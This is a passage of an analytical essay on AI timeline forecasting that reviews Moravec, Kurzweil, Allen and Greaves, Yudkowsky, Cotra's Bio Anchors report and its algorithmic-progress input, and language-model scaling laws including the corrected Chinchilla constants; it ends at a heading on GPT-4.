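Moravec's main forecast is not due yet, but some of his intermediate ones are, and they did badly. *The Universal Robot* predicted general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 that would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune up cars. Robots that learn from experience would follow by 2020, robots that rehearse their tasks in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason by 2040. No robot like the first kind was on sale by 2010. The order was wrong too, because programs that reason in ordinary language matured before robots that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

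He was also wrong about the method. In 1991 he counted neural networks among the fads of the 1980s, which produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Nearly all leading AI systems now use neural networks.

His own paper shows a weakness in his argument about cost. In it, he pointed out that a trained program can be copied into any number of machines, and he imagined training done on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's. A company that can sell a million copies has good reason to devote a very expensive computer to making the original, as AI companies later did.

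### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Moravec had extended one trend, but Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* claimed that technological change in general has been at least exponential for as long as technology has existed, and that biological evolution followed the same pattern before that. He attributed this to positive feedback, in which each stage of progress produces better methods for achieving the next. Moravec's paper describes an example from the computer industry. During the 1980s engineers began to design computers on cheap, powerful workstations, and the time needed to bring out a new generation fell from two years to less than nine months.

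Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes the forecasts Kurzweil drew from this. By around 2020, a $1,000 computer would at least match the brain's processing power. By 2029, developers would have largely mastered the software of intelligence, and the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) expected machines to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century. He dates the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation beyond recognition, to 2045.

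The hardware forecast depends on which estimate of the brain's computing speed one uses. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure from the year before, and no $1,000 computer of 2020 came close to it. The date Kurzweil forecast for the software is still three years away. He needed a separate argument for that date, because a chart of computer prices can't be used to predict how long it takes to write a program. He argued that brain scanning was also improving exponentially, so engineers would be able to copy the brain's methods.

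### Allen and Greaves on software

The objection that software needs its own breakthroughs is older than Kurzweil's forecasts. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already powerful enough but that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the case in October 2011, in an article for MIT Technology Review called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), by a project that studies AI forecasts, sets out its steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

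- Scientists could gain a detailed understanding of the brain.
- Engineers could duplicate a brain.
- AI researchers could create something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. On the first, they wrote that Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, and they saw no sign of such an acceleration. In their view, neuroscience advances irregularly, through surprises such as the discovery that the adult brain can reorganise itself. They also believed in what they called a complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated they find the next level. Each new insight then takes more work than the last, so steady effort produces slowing progress.

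They thought copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their analogy that even someone with a complete anatomical diagram of a bird couldn't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. They also thought that AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was a long way from its goal, was not improving exponentially, and would be slowed by the same brake.

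If understanding the brain is a precondition, this argument defeats a forecast based on hardware alone, because doubling a computer's speed does not double the rate at which neuroscientists understand what they see. But Allen and Greaves did not show that it is a precondition for the third route, which most AI researchers were taking. Their case against 2045 also relied on a trend of slowing progress, which they had not measured. AI Impacts objects that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, nobody can tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal will fall short by a particular date.

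Within days, Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, rejected the claim that cognition must be understood first. His *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to that in their bird analogy, and scanning has not yet produced an artificial mind. Still, Cannon was right that someone might build something without understanding it first.

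### Kurzweil's reply, and Popper's argument

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book that Allen's title parodied. Kurzweil argued that the genome holds far too little information to specify each of the brain's connections separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Moravec had made the same point in 1998, comparing 100 billion neurons with a genome of a few billion bits. This is a fair reply to the complexity brake, although a short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to understand.

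Allen and Greaves had also objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil answered by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the temperature and pressure of a gas very accurately even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He said the price and power of computers similarly follow a smooth curve, even though nobody can predict which company or research project will succeed.

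If 10,000 independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. The total is therefore predictable to within a few percent, even though the outcome of each project is uncertain. The cost of computing depends on thousands of small improvements, so the comparison is reasonable, and the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues support it.

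The argument from the total progress of many projects is much weaker for AI software. It requires the projects to be independent, and for decades AI projects were not. They had the same few funders, used similar machines and were all hurt when money ran short. A total also doesn't help predict an event that depends on one missing idea. Someone who knows that a field makes about 1,000 discoveries a decade still doesn't know whether the necessary one will be among them.

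Popper argued that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, because no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results without first obtaining them. This argument does not rule out every forecast that depends on new knowledge. Moravec's hardware forecast succeeded even though chipmakers needed one invention after another to keep the trend going, and even though he guessed some of the inventions wrongly. In 1998 he thought that components based on quantum interference would probably start to take over in chips towards the end of the following decade. They did not, but computing kept getting cheaper by other means.

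Moravec's AI forecasts show where Popper's argument does apply. He tried to predict how intelligent software would come about, and he backed robotics over neural networks. That meant predicting the content of future knowledge, and he got it wrong, as Popper would have expected.

### Three factors, one of them measured

Yudkowsky accepts that some things about the future are predictable, including that people will eventually build AGI. What he denies is that Moravec's method could give the date. In his analysis the date depends on three things:

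- how much computing power is available at each time, which people can measure and extrapolate
- how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms grows, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

The last of these is a function of how much developers know about intelligence. As their knowledge grows, the computer they need might shrink from enormous to small. The brain marks at most one point on this function. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons usually fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel a lot of work that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. Moravec conceded part of this in his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, which granted that more abstract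 programs would need less computing power but would be harder to find.

An invented example shows how much the unmeasured factors matter. Suppose everyone knows for certain that the computing power available to developers will grow tenfold every five years, or 0.2 powers of ten a year. Nobody knows how much AGI would require with today's knowledge. It might be a thousand times what is available now (a gap of 3 powers of ten) or a billion times (a gap of 9). Nobody knows whether better algorithms will reduce the requirement by 0, 0.1 or 0.3 powers of ten a year. The number of years until AGI is the gap divided by the combined yearly progress from hardware and algorithms.

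| Computing power needed with today's knowledge | Requirement never falls | Falls tenfold per decade | Falls a thousandfold per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times what is available | 15 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| A billion times what is available | 45 years | 30 years | 18 years |

Every cell in the table assumes a perfect hardware forecast, yet the time to AGI still ranges from 6 to 45 years. The table also assumes that knowledge improves smoothly, which makes the date easier to forecast. If one discovery suddenly cuts the requirement by a factor of a million, AGI may arrive soon after that discovery, whenever it comes.

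How much an unknown factor weakens a prediction depends on how steep the known trend is, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that ignorance of any one factor invalidates the prediction. If computing power in the example grew tenfold every year, the same six cases would give dates between about 2 and 9 years away. Similarly, when Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^13 to 10^14, his date stayed at about 2030 because the cost of computing had meanwhile begun to fall faster.

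Yudkowsky also objects that the same method could be applied to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should appear when computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that computers use both energy and computation quite differently from brains. The comparison shows that matching the brain on one resource isn't enough, by itself, to predict AGI. But Moravec had some evidence that computing power was the right resource. In thirty years of robot vision, a million instructions a second had been enough to track a white line, and a hundred million had been enough to follow a road. Programs that read print and recognised speech improved similarly as they got faster machines. No comparable record links a computer's abilities to its power consumption. Moravec's evidence supports computing power as one cause of progress, though it doesn't establish how much of it a human-level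 machine needs.

### Systems built without a science of cognition

AI progress since 2011 counts against Allen and Greaves's premise. Developers trained neural networks on very large amounts of data, using an automatic procedure to adjust billions of numerical weights until the networks made good predictions. The resulting language models write working software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Neuroscientists had not explained how people do these things, and the developers cannot explain in detail how their models do them. This approach is the third of the three routes in the 2011 article. It has achieved much more than Allen and Greaves expected, without the understanding they thought it required.

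Defenders of Allen and Greaves point out that the prediction about 2045 has not failed, since these systems still lack some human abilities. But Allen and Greaves's premise about how anyone could build such software looks much weaker than it did in 2011. Their defenders also point out that developers had to learn a lot about which network designs work and how to train them. That is engineering knowledge, like a baker's knowledge of how to leaven bread, and Allen and Greaves had asked for a science of cognition.

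None of this shows that hardware trends could have predicted when these systems would arrive. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, the largest computers were powerful enough in the early 2000s, about two decades before language models came into general use. His argument about affordability explains part of the delay. The rest depended on methods and data that his chart did not include, so a forecaster in 2005 could not have used it to tell whether the delay would last five years or fifty.

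Moravec compares well with the other forecasters of his day. He reported in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Those researchers knew as much as anyone about the difficulties of AI software, and progress since then has made their estimate look much worse than his. But praising him for 2030 singles out one date from a series of forecasts that kept changing. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations a second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach this in about ten years. Nobody funded such a project, so that forecast was never tested.

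Moravec had long-run, reliable data on the cost of computing, a fair idea of the inputs behind the trend, and considered answers to the main reasons for expecting it to break. His target was the computing power needed to run a program as capable as a brain, which he knew only to within a factor of about a hundred, even on his own assumptions. His only estimate of the computing power needed to produce such a program was a guess that the computers used for training might be a thousand times as powerful as the robots.

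## The Bio Anchors report and the input that made it wrong

Moravec estimated how much computing power it takes to run a program as capable as a brain, but training such a program takes far more. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated this larger amount and the year a developer could afford it. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), is usually called Bio Anchors. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and judges its central date about twenty years too late.

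Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a single model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is close to AGI, but it is defined by its effects rather than by a list of abilities. She put the chance that a developer could afford to train it at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

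Her trend was in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If better methods halve the compute that a task needs, a developer with the same computers has twice the effective compute. With a steady growth rate, the date follows by division:

years to wait = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

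If a model needs a thousand times the compute available today and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is three years.

### How much compute it takes to train a mind

Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second. The brain has roughly 10^15 connections between neurons, each connection carries a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one operation. (Her colleague Joe Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, a range that includes both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures.) She multiplied by ten because the artificial systems of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. A transformative model would then need about 10^16 operations per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second.

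A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10^17 operations a second. But as Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) points out, it would have needed about 300,000 years for even the smallest training run that Cotra derived from the brain's processing power. She calculated those runs as

training compute = F × H × D

where F is the number of operations per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and D is the number of training examples. The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For a slot machine player this is about a second, and for somebody learning to found companies it may be ten years. D depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 of them and used the way data needs had grown with size in existing networks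 to estimate D. In Alexander's rounded version, D comes to about 10^14.

Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty and allowed anything from one second to about thirty years. She split this range into three parts, the middle one running from a thousand to a million seconds. The midpoint of that part on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or nine hours. Using that midpoint gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 operations.

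She added three anchors that start from other biological quantities. For the lifetime anchor, she counted the operations a brain performs while a child grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, the total is 10^24, not much more than developers had used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. She thought this was far too low, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and raised it to about 10^28. For the evolution anchor, she counted the operations in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Alexander's version treats every animal as a roundworm and assumes 10^20 animals, each doing 10^5 operations a second, for 10^16 seconds. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain's processing power but gave the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8.

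| Anchor | Typical training compute (FLOP) | Weight (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one brain | 10^28 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10 |
| More than any of these | – | 10 |

The FLOP values come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, and the weights come from Alexander's summary. Epoch AI reverses two of the weights, giving the short horizon 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent. The weights express Cotra's judgement and could not have been calculated from data. The typical FLOP values span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each anchor also had a wide spread.

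### From compute to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so the medium-horizon run would have cost about $3 × 10^17, far more than the world's yearly output. Cotra projected three trends that would make it affordable. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She also expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, depending on the anchor, until that progress reached a limit.

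A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these inputs combine. By 2045 the price would have halved ten times, so a dollar would buy about 10^20 operations. Spending on one training run would have reached its cap of 1 percent of American output. Output was about $21 trillion in 2020 and would be about $44 trillion at the 3 percent growth that Cotra assumed, so the run could cost $440 billion and use about 4.5 × 10^31 operations. Better algorithms would also have reached the limit she set for this anchor, a total gain of a factor of 1,000. Effective compute would then be 4.5 × 10^34, just above the 3 × 10^34 needed. The overall median is some years later because 35 percent of the weight is on possibilities that need more compute.

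Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess was an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, with 2 percent in the conservative version and 45 percent in the aggressive one. The median alone doesn't show how much the forecast depended on inputs she chose by judgement.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

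Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in the 2021 dialogue where he also criticised Moravec, repeating his objection that brains and computers use computation too differently to be compared this way. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will too once they build ships as big as the Moon. Ships were getting bigger, but the Moon's size has nothing to do with what makes a spaceship work.

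Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the estimate obsolete. He argued that if AGI arrived in 2040, developers would have used methods nobody knew in 2021, and the quantities Cotra had estimated might not apply to the design that worked. If it arrived in 2025, they might have used known methods, but her dates would still be wrong. He added that her median of 2050 fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away.

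Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the calculation. Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to take one particular route, training a huge model with methods like those of 2020. If somebody found a cheaper route first, transformative AI would come sooner, so her estimate gave a soft upper limit on the date. Karnofsky valued the method for this reason, even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In response to Platt's law, he pointed out that his own median was forty years away, and that other people who had used the same report had medians of fifteen years or less.

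This is a good answer to the point about new methods, because a new method can only make the date earlier, and the limit is on how late it can be. Yudkowsky replied that the limit holds only if the compute-heavy route works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the existing designs would probably work, given enough compute and some decades of further innovation.

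But Cotra used her result as a central estimate, not only as an upper limit. She thought the model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because data, testing or regulation might hold developers up, and underestimate it in the long run, because researchers would probably find other routes. She assumed these errors would roughly cancel. People planning around a 10 percent chance by 2031 also treated the model's output as an estimate rather than a limit. The 2052 date is still tenable as an upper limit, but an upper limit is no reason to think 2050 more likely than 2030.

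Progress since then has fit Karnofsky's view of the methods better than Yudkowsky's. Alexander finds no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect. He counts one relevant change of pace since the report, in 2024, when developers began to have models do much more computation while answering. Models have also far surpassed GPT-3, but developers changed the training as well as the scale, so this is not a clean test of what Yudkowsky said about GPT. Yudkowsky's view of the date has held up better. He had argued that AGI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone replaced it, and quick success now looks more likely than it did.

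### Expected and measured growth

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, published a revised model in 2023 that accounted for AI speeding up AI research. By Alexander's account, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the model's other main result, that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

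In February 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data Epoch AI had since collected, and Alexander used the comparison to assess Cotra's report too. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x. They had estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0x. Their estimates of spending and prices were much closer, although they did not account for training runs getting longer.

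Dividing the expected 3.6x annual growth in effective compute by the 1.3x expected from algorithmic progress leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. Physical compute actually grew 3.6x a year, which matches the first figure only by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress therefore accounts for about three quarters of the error.

Suppose transformative AI needs 10^12 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, which took about 10^23 operations to train. The target is then about 10^35 operations, close to the medium-horizon anchor. The table shows how long reaching the target would take at several constant growth rates. The last column shows how far the date moves if the target is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

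| Growth assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 | Effect of a thousandfold error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025, without limits | 2.4x | 31 | 2051 | 7.8 years |
| Expected growth in Alexander's comparison | 3.6x | 22 | 2042 | 5.4 years |
| The same, with algorithmic progress corrected to 3.0x | 8.3x | 13 | 2033 | 3.3 years |
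| Measured growth | 10.7x | 12 | 2032 | 2.9 years |

The first row shows why a constant 3.6x gives 2042 although Cotra's median was 2052. She expected spending to surge until 2025 and grow more slowly afterwards. Prices that halve every 2.5 years give 1.32x more compute per dollar each year, and spending that doubles every two years gives another 1.41x. With 1.3x from algorithms, the product is about 2.4x, and her limits would have reduced it further later on. Crox starts from a similar figure, comparing about 2.5x a year in Davidson's original settings with about 12x in Epoch AI's data.

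In this simplified version, the mistake about growth moved the date by about ten years. At the measured growth rate, even a thousandfold mistake about the target would move it by only about three years.

### A number from six image classifiers

Cotra warned readers about the weak input. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this component than on any other main one. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to a halving of the required compute every 16 months, or progress of about 1.7x a year.

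Cotra then slowed this to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the compute needed to recognise images, but not the compute needed for a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. These arguments are sensible, though she said that other people might adjust the number in the opposite direction.

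If she had used 1.7x unadjusted, expected growth would have been 4.7x a year and twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years, so the adjustment added about four years. Using image recognition as the measure added another five, since replacing 1.7x with 3.0x shortens the time to 13 years. Alexander attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020 and researchers had already found the obvious savings, while there was far more left to improve at the frontier of AI.

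The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed the problem before the data came in, though his main complaint was that Bio Anchors was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, including enough to rerun evolution. Alexander disagrees because every forecast has background assumptions, and Cotra used hers to calculate something that was not obvious. But Nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that the algorithmic progress estimate rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". A model with six anchors and hundreds of pages of argument can depend mainly on one or two numbers, and readers may trust those numbers more because of the careful work around them.

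Cotra provided a spreadsheet so that people could try other values. In 2022, Alexander used it with the faster 16-to-18-month halving for algorithms, but he also lowered the spending cap, assumed slower economic growth and a slower fall in computing prices, and changed the weights. These changes pushed the date in opposite directions, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the model seem robust and hid how sensitive the date was to one of the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, recalls entering his own values in the same spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on taste. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, and that he had not started with an answer in mind.

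Two other reviewers criticised how the model handled uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) objects that Cotra used single values for several key trends, so her uncertainty about them did not affect the final probabilities. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, while the other reviewer expected slower hardware progress and later dates.

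If growth is fixed at 3.6x a year, a target nine to fifteen orders of magnitude away takes 16 to 27 years to reach. If the target is fixed at twelve orders, the table's growth rates of 2.4x to 10.7x a year give a wait of 12 to 31 years. Cotra spread her probability over the distance to the target but largely left out uncertainty about growth, which turned out to be larger. A distribution over growth rates would have put more probability on both early and late dates.

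Other forecasters would not necessarily have corrected the error. When analysts put 2022 estimates from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) into Cotra's model, it gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100.

### The target is still a guess

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Better growth rates account for only part of that change. Crox found that they moved full automation of the economy, the event Davidson modelled, from 2040 to late 2034. He then lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations, counted with 2022 algorithms. He based this on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research work, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute.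 Together the two changes gave late 2028. His central scenario also allows for slower growth in compute, and still reaches full automation by the end of 2028. The 2030 date is the average across his scenarios.

Crox conceded that the 2.5 percent was hard to base on data. He also tried 1 and 10 percent, along with other changes to the growth rates and the remaining gap, and got full automation in about 2036 and by the end of 2026, respectively. So the shift from 2034 to 2028 depends on a judgement about what existing systems can do, much as Cotra's target depended on a judgement about brains.

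People have been able to check the growth rates in Bio Anchors. The anchors are mostly untested, because AGI has not arrived and so nobody knows how much compute it requires. Alexander observes that a 2030 date fits what informed people now expect. But those people have watched the same trends, so their agreement is weak evidence that the target is right. He also thinks the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, though he allows that this may be luck.

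Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been even roughly tested. Six years of growth at 10.7x a year multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 million, which takes GPT-3's 10^23 operations to the equivalent of about 10^29 with 2020 algorithms. This is above the lifetime anchor's 10^28, to which Cotra gave a weight of 5 percent. If no system yet counts as transformative, that anchor was probably too low, as she suspected. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor about three years later. Alexander already rules out the shortest horizons because AI systems now complete tasks that take people hours, but task length is not the same as Cotra's effective horizon length. A model trained on short examples may learn to do long tasks, in which case the length of the tasks it can do is weak evidence of how much compute its training needed.

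### How fast algorithmic progress is now

Repeating Cotra's calculation requires a better number for algorithmic progress, and estimates still vary widely. The usual figure, given in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, is that new training techniques and better data make models of a given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" is something of a misnomer, because part of the saving comes from better data.

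The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on a general index of AI ability and, for each score, picks out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line to each group and averages the slopes, using weights chosen by judgement. The
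 result is that the compute needed for a given score falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or by half every two months.

Estimates based on individual inventions are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a two- to threefold saving to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Five other well-known improvements to the design and training of language models add less than 1.5x in total, and further tricks perhaps another 2x. Together these multiply to at most 9x over several years, whereas Epoch AI's rate would give 9x in two. The 9x excludes some advances that the analysis counts separately, such as those that let models handle long texts. Comparisons of successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models at equal compute give between about 1x and 10x a year, with a best guess of 4x from very few data points.

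Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. Latecomers know that the level is attainable, can copy published methods, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. Cotra needed the rate at which better methods speed progress toward a level that no one has reached. If that rate were 60x a year and physical compute grew 3.6x a year, developers would have gained twelve orders of magnitude in about five years and reached 10^35 in 2025. Epoch AI's 3x gives 2032, and Cotra's original 1.3x gives 2038 even with the measured growth in physical compute.

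Using a single multiplier may also be wrong. Crox warns that gains from better algorithms may differ between kinds of tasks, or may not carry over to the next generation of models. In that case, no single number for effective compute describes developers' progress.

Cotra had a long data series for computing prices, shorter ones for spending and algorithms, separate estimates of the inputs, and explicit limits at which she expected the trends to slow. She knew the target level only to within many orders of magnitude, and most critics focused on that uncertainty. The error found so far was in an input. More measurements of how cheaply developers could train language models would have reduced it without any theory of intelligence, but hardly anyone had made such measurements in 2020.

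## Predicting a language model's error before it is trained

Cotra had little data on how cheaply developers could train language models. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI published detailed measurements of a closely related quantity, prediction error. They trained models of many sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as the models, the training text and the compute grew. Developers now use such curves to forecast how well a large model will predict text before training it. These forecasts are among the most accurate in AI, but researchers still disagree about why they work.

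### Loss and the formula for it

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, 10 percent gives 2.30 and 1 percent gives 4.61. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text not used in training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

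A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, its training data and its compute. The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, a floor that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict the next word of most sentences with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. If α is 0.34, ten times as many parameters divide the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

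### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the corrected constants

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) disagreed about that choice. Kaplan's group found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, according to a survey of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). At that rate, a developer with 100 times the compute would use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so 100 times the compute would call for ten times as much of each. They applied this result to a model named Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

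Much of the disagreement came from whether researchers counted the embedding parameters, a table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. This table is a large part of a small model and a small part of a large one, so leaving it out changes the slope. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement with small models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* by counting parameters both ways.

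The constants in Hoffmann's formula later turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, and found that the printed formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's group had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large for a typical run. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the group's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the same runs in another way and got a still higher floor for the loss.

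With Hoffmann's printed constants, the loss for a model of Chinchilla's size is

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes a hundred times the compute and has a predicted error of 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or 1.81. The table shows the same calculation with the other two sets of constants.

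| Constants | Irreducible loss | Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's group, as printed | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 2.02 | 1.95 |

All three rows come from largely the same training runs, but their forecasts for the bigger model differ by 0.14, which is more than the improvement in any row. The printed formula predicts a loss for the bigger model slightly below the floor in the second row, which no model could reach if the corrected constants are right. The largest models in Hoffmann's data had about 16 billion parameters, so every loss in the table is an extrapolation.

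Most of the difference comes from the floor, which is hard to see in small models because their other two terms are still large. Leaving the floor out is worse, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that it can make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a test in which Pythia, a family of openly published models, had to predict the last word of passages. A power law without a floor, fitted to the smaller models, predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average forecast error from about 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of the models and to 10 percent for another.

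### GPT-4 and later forecasts

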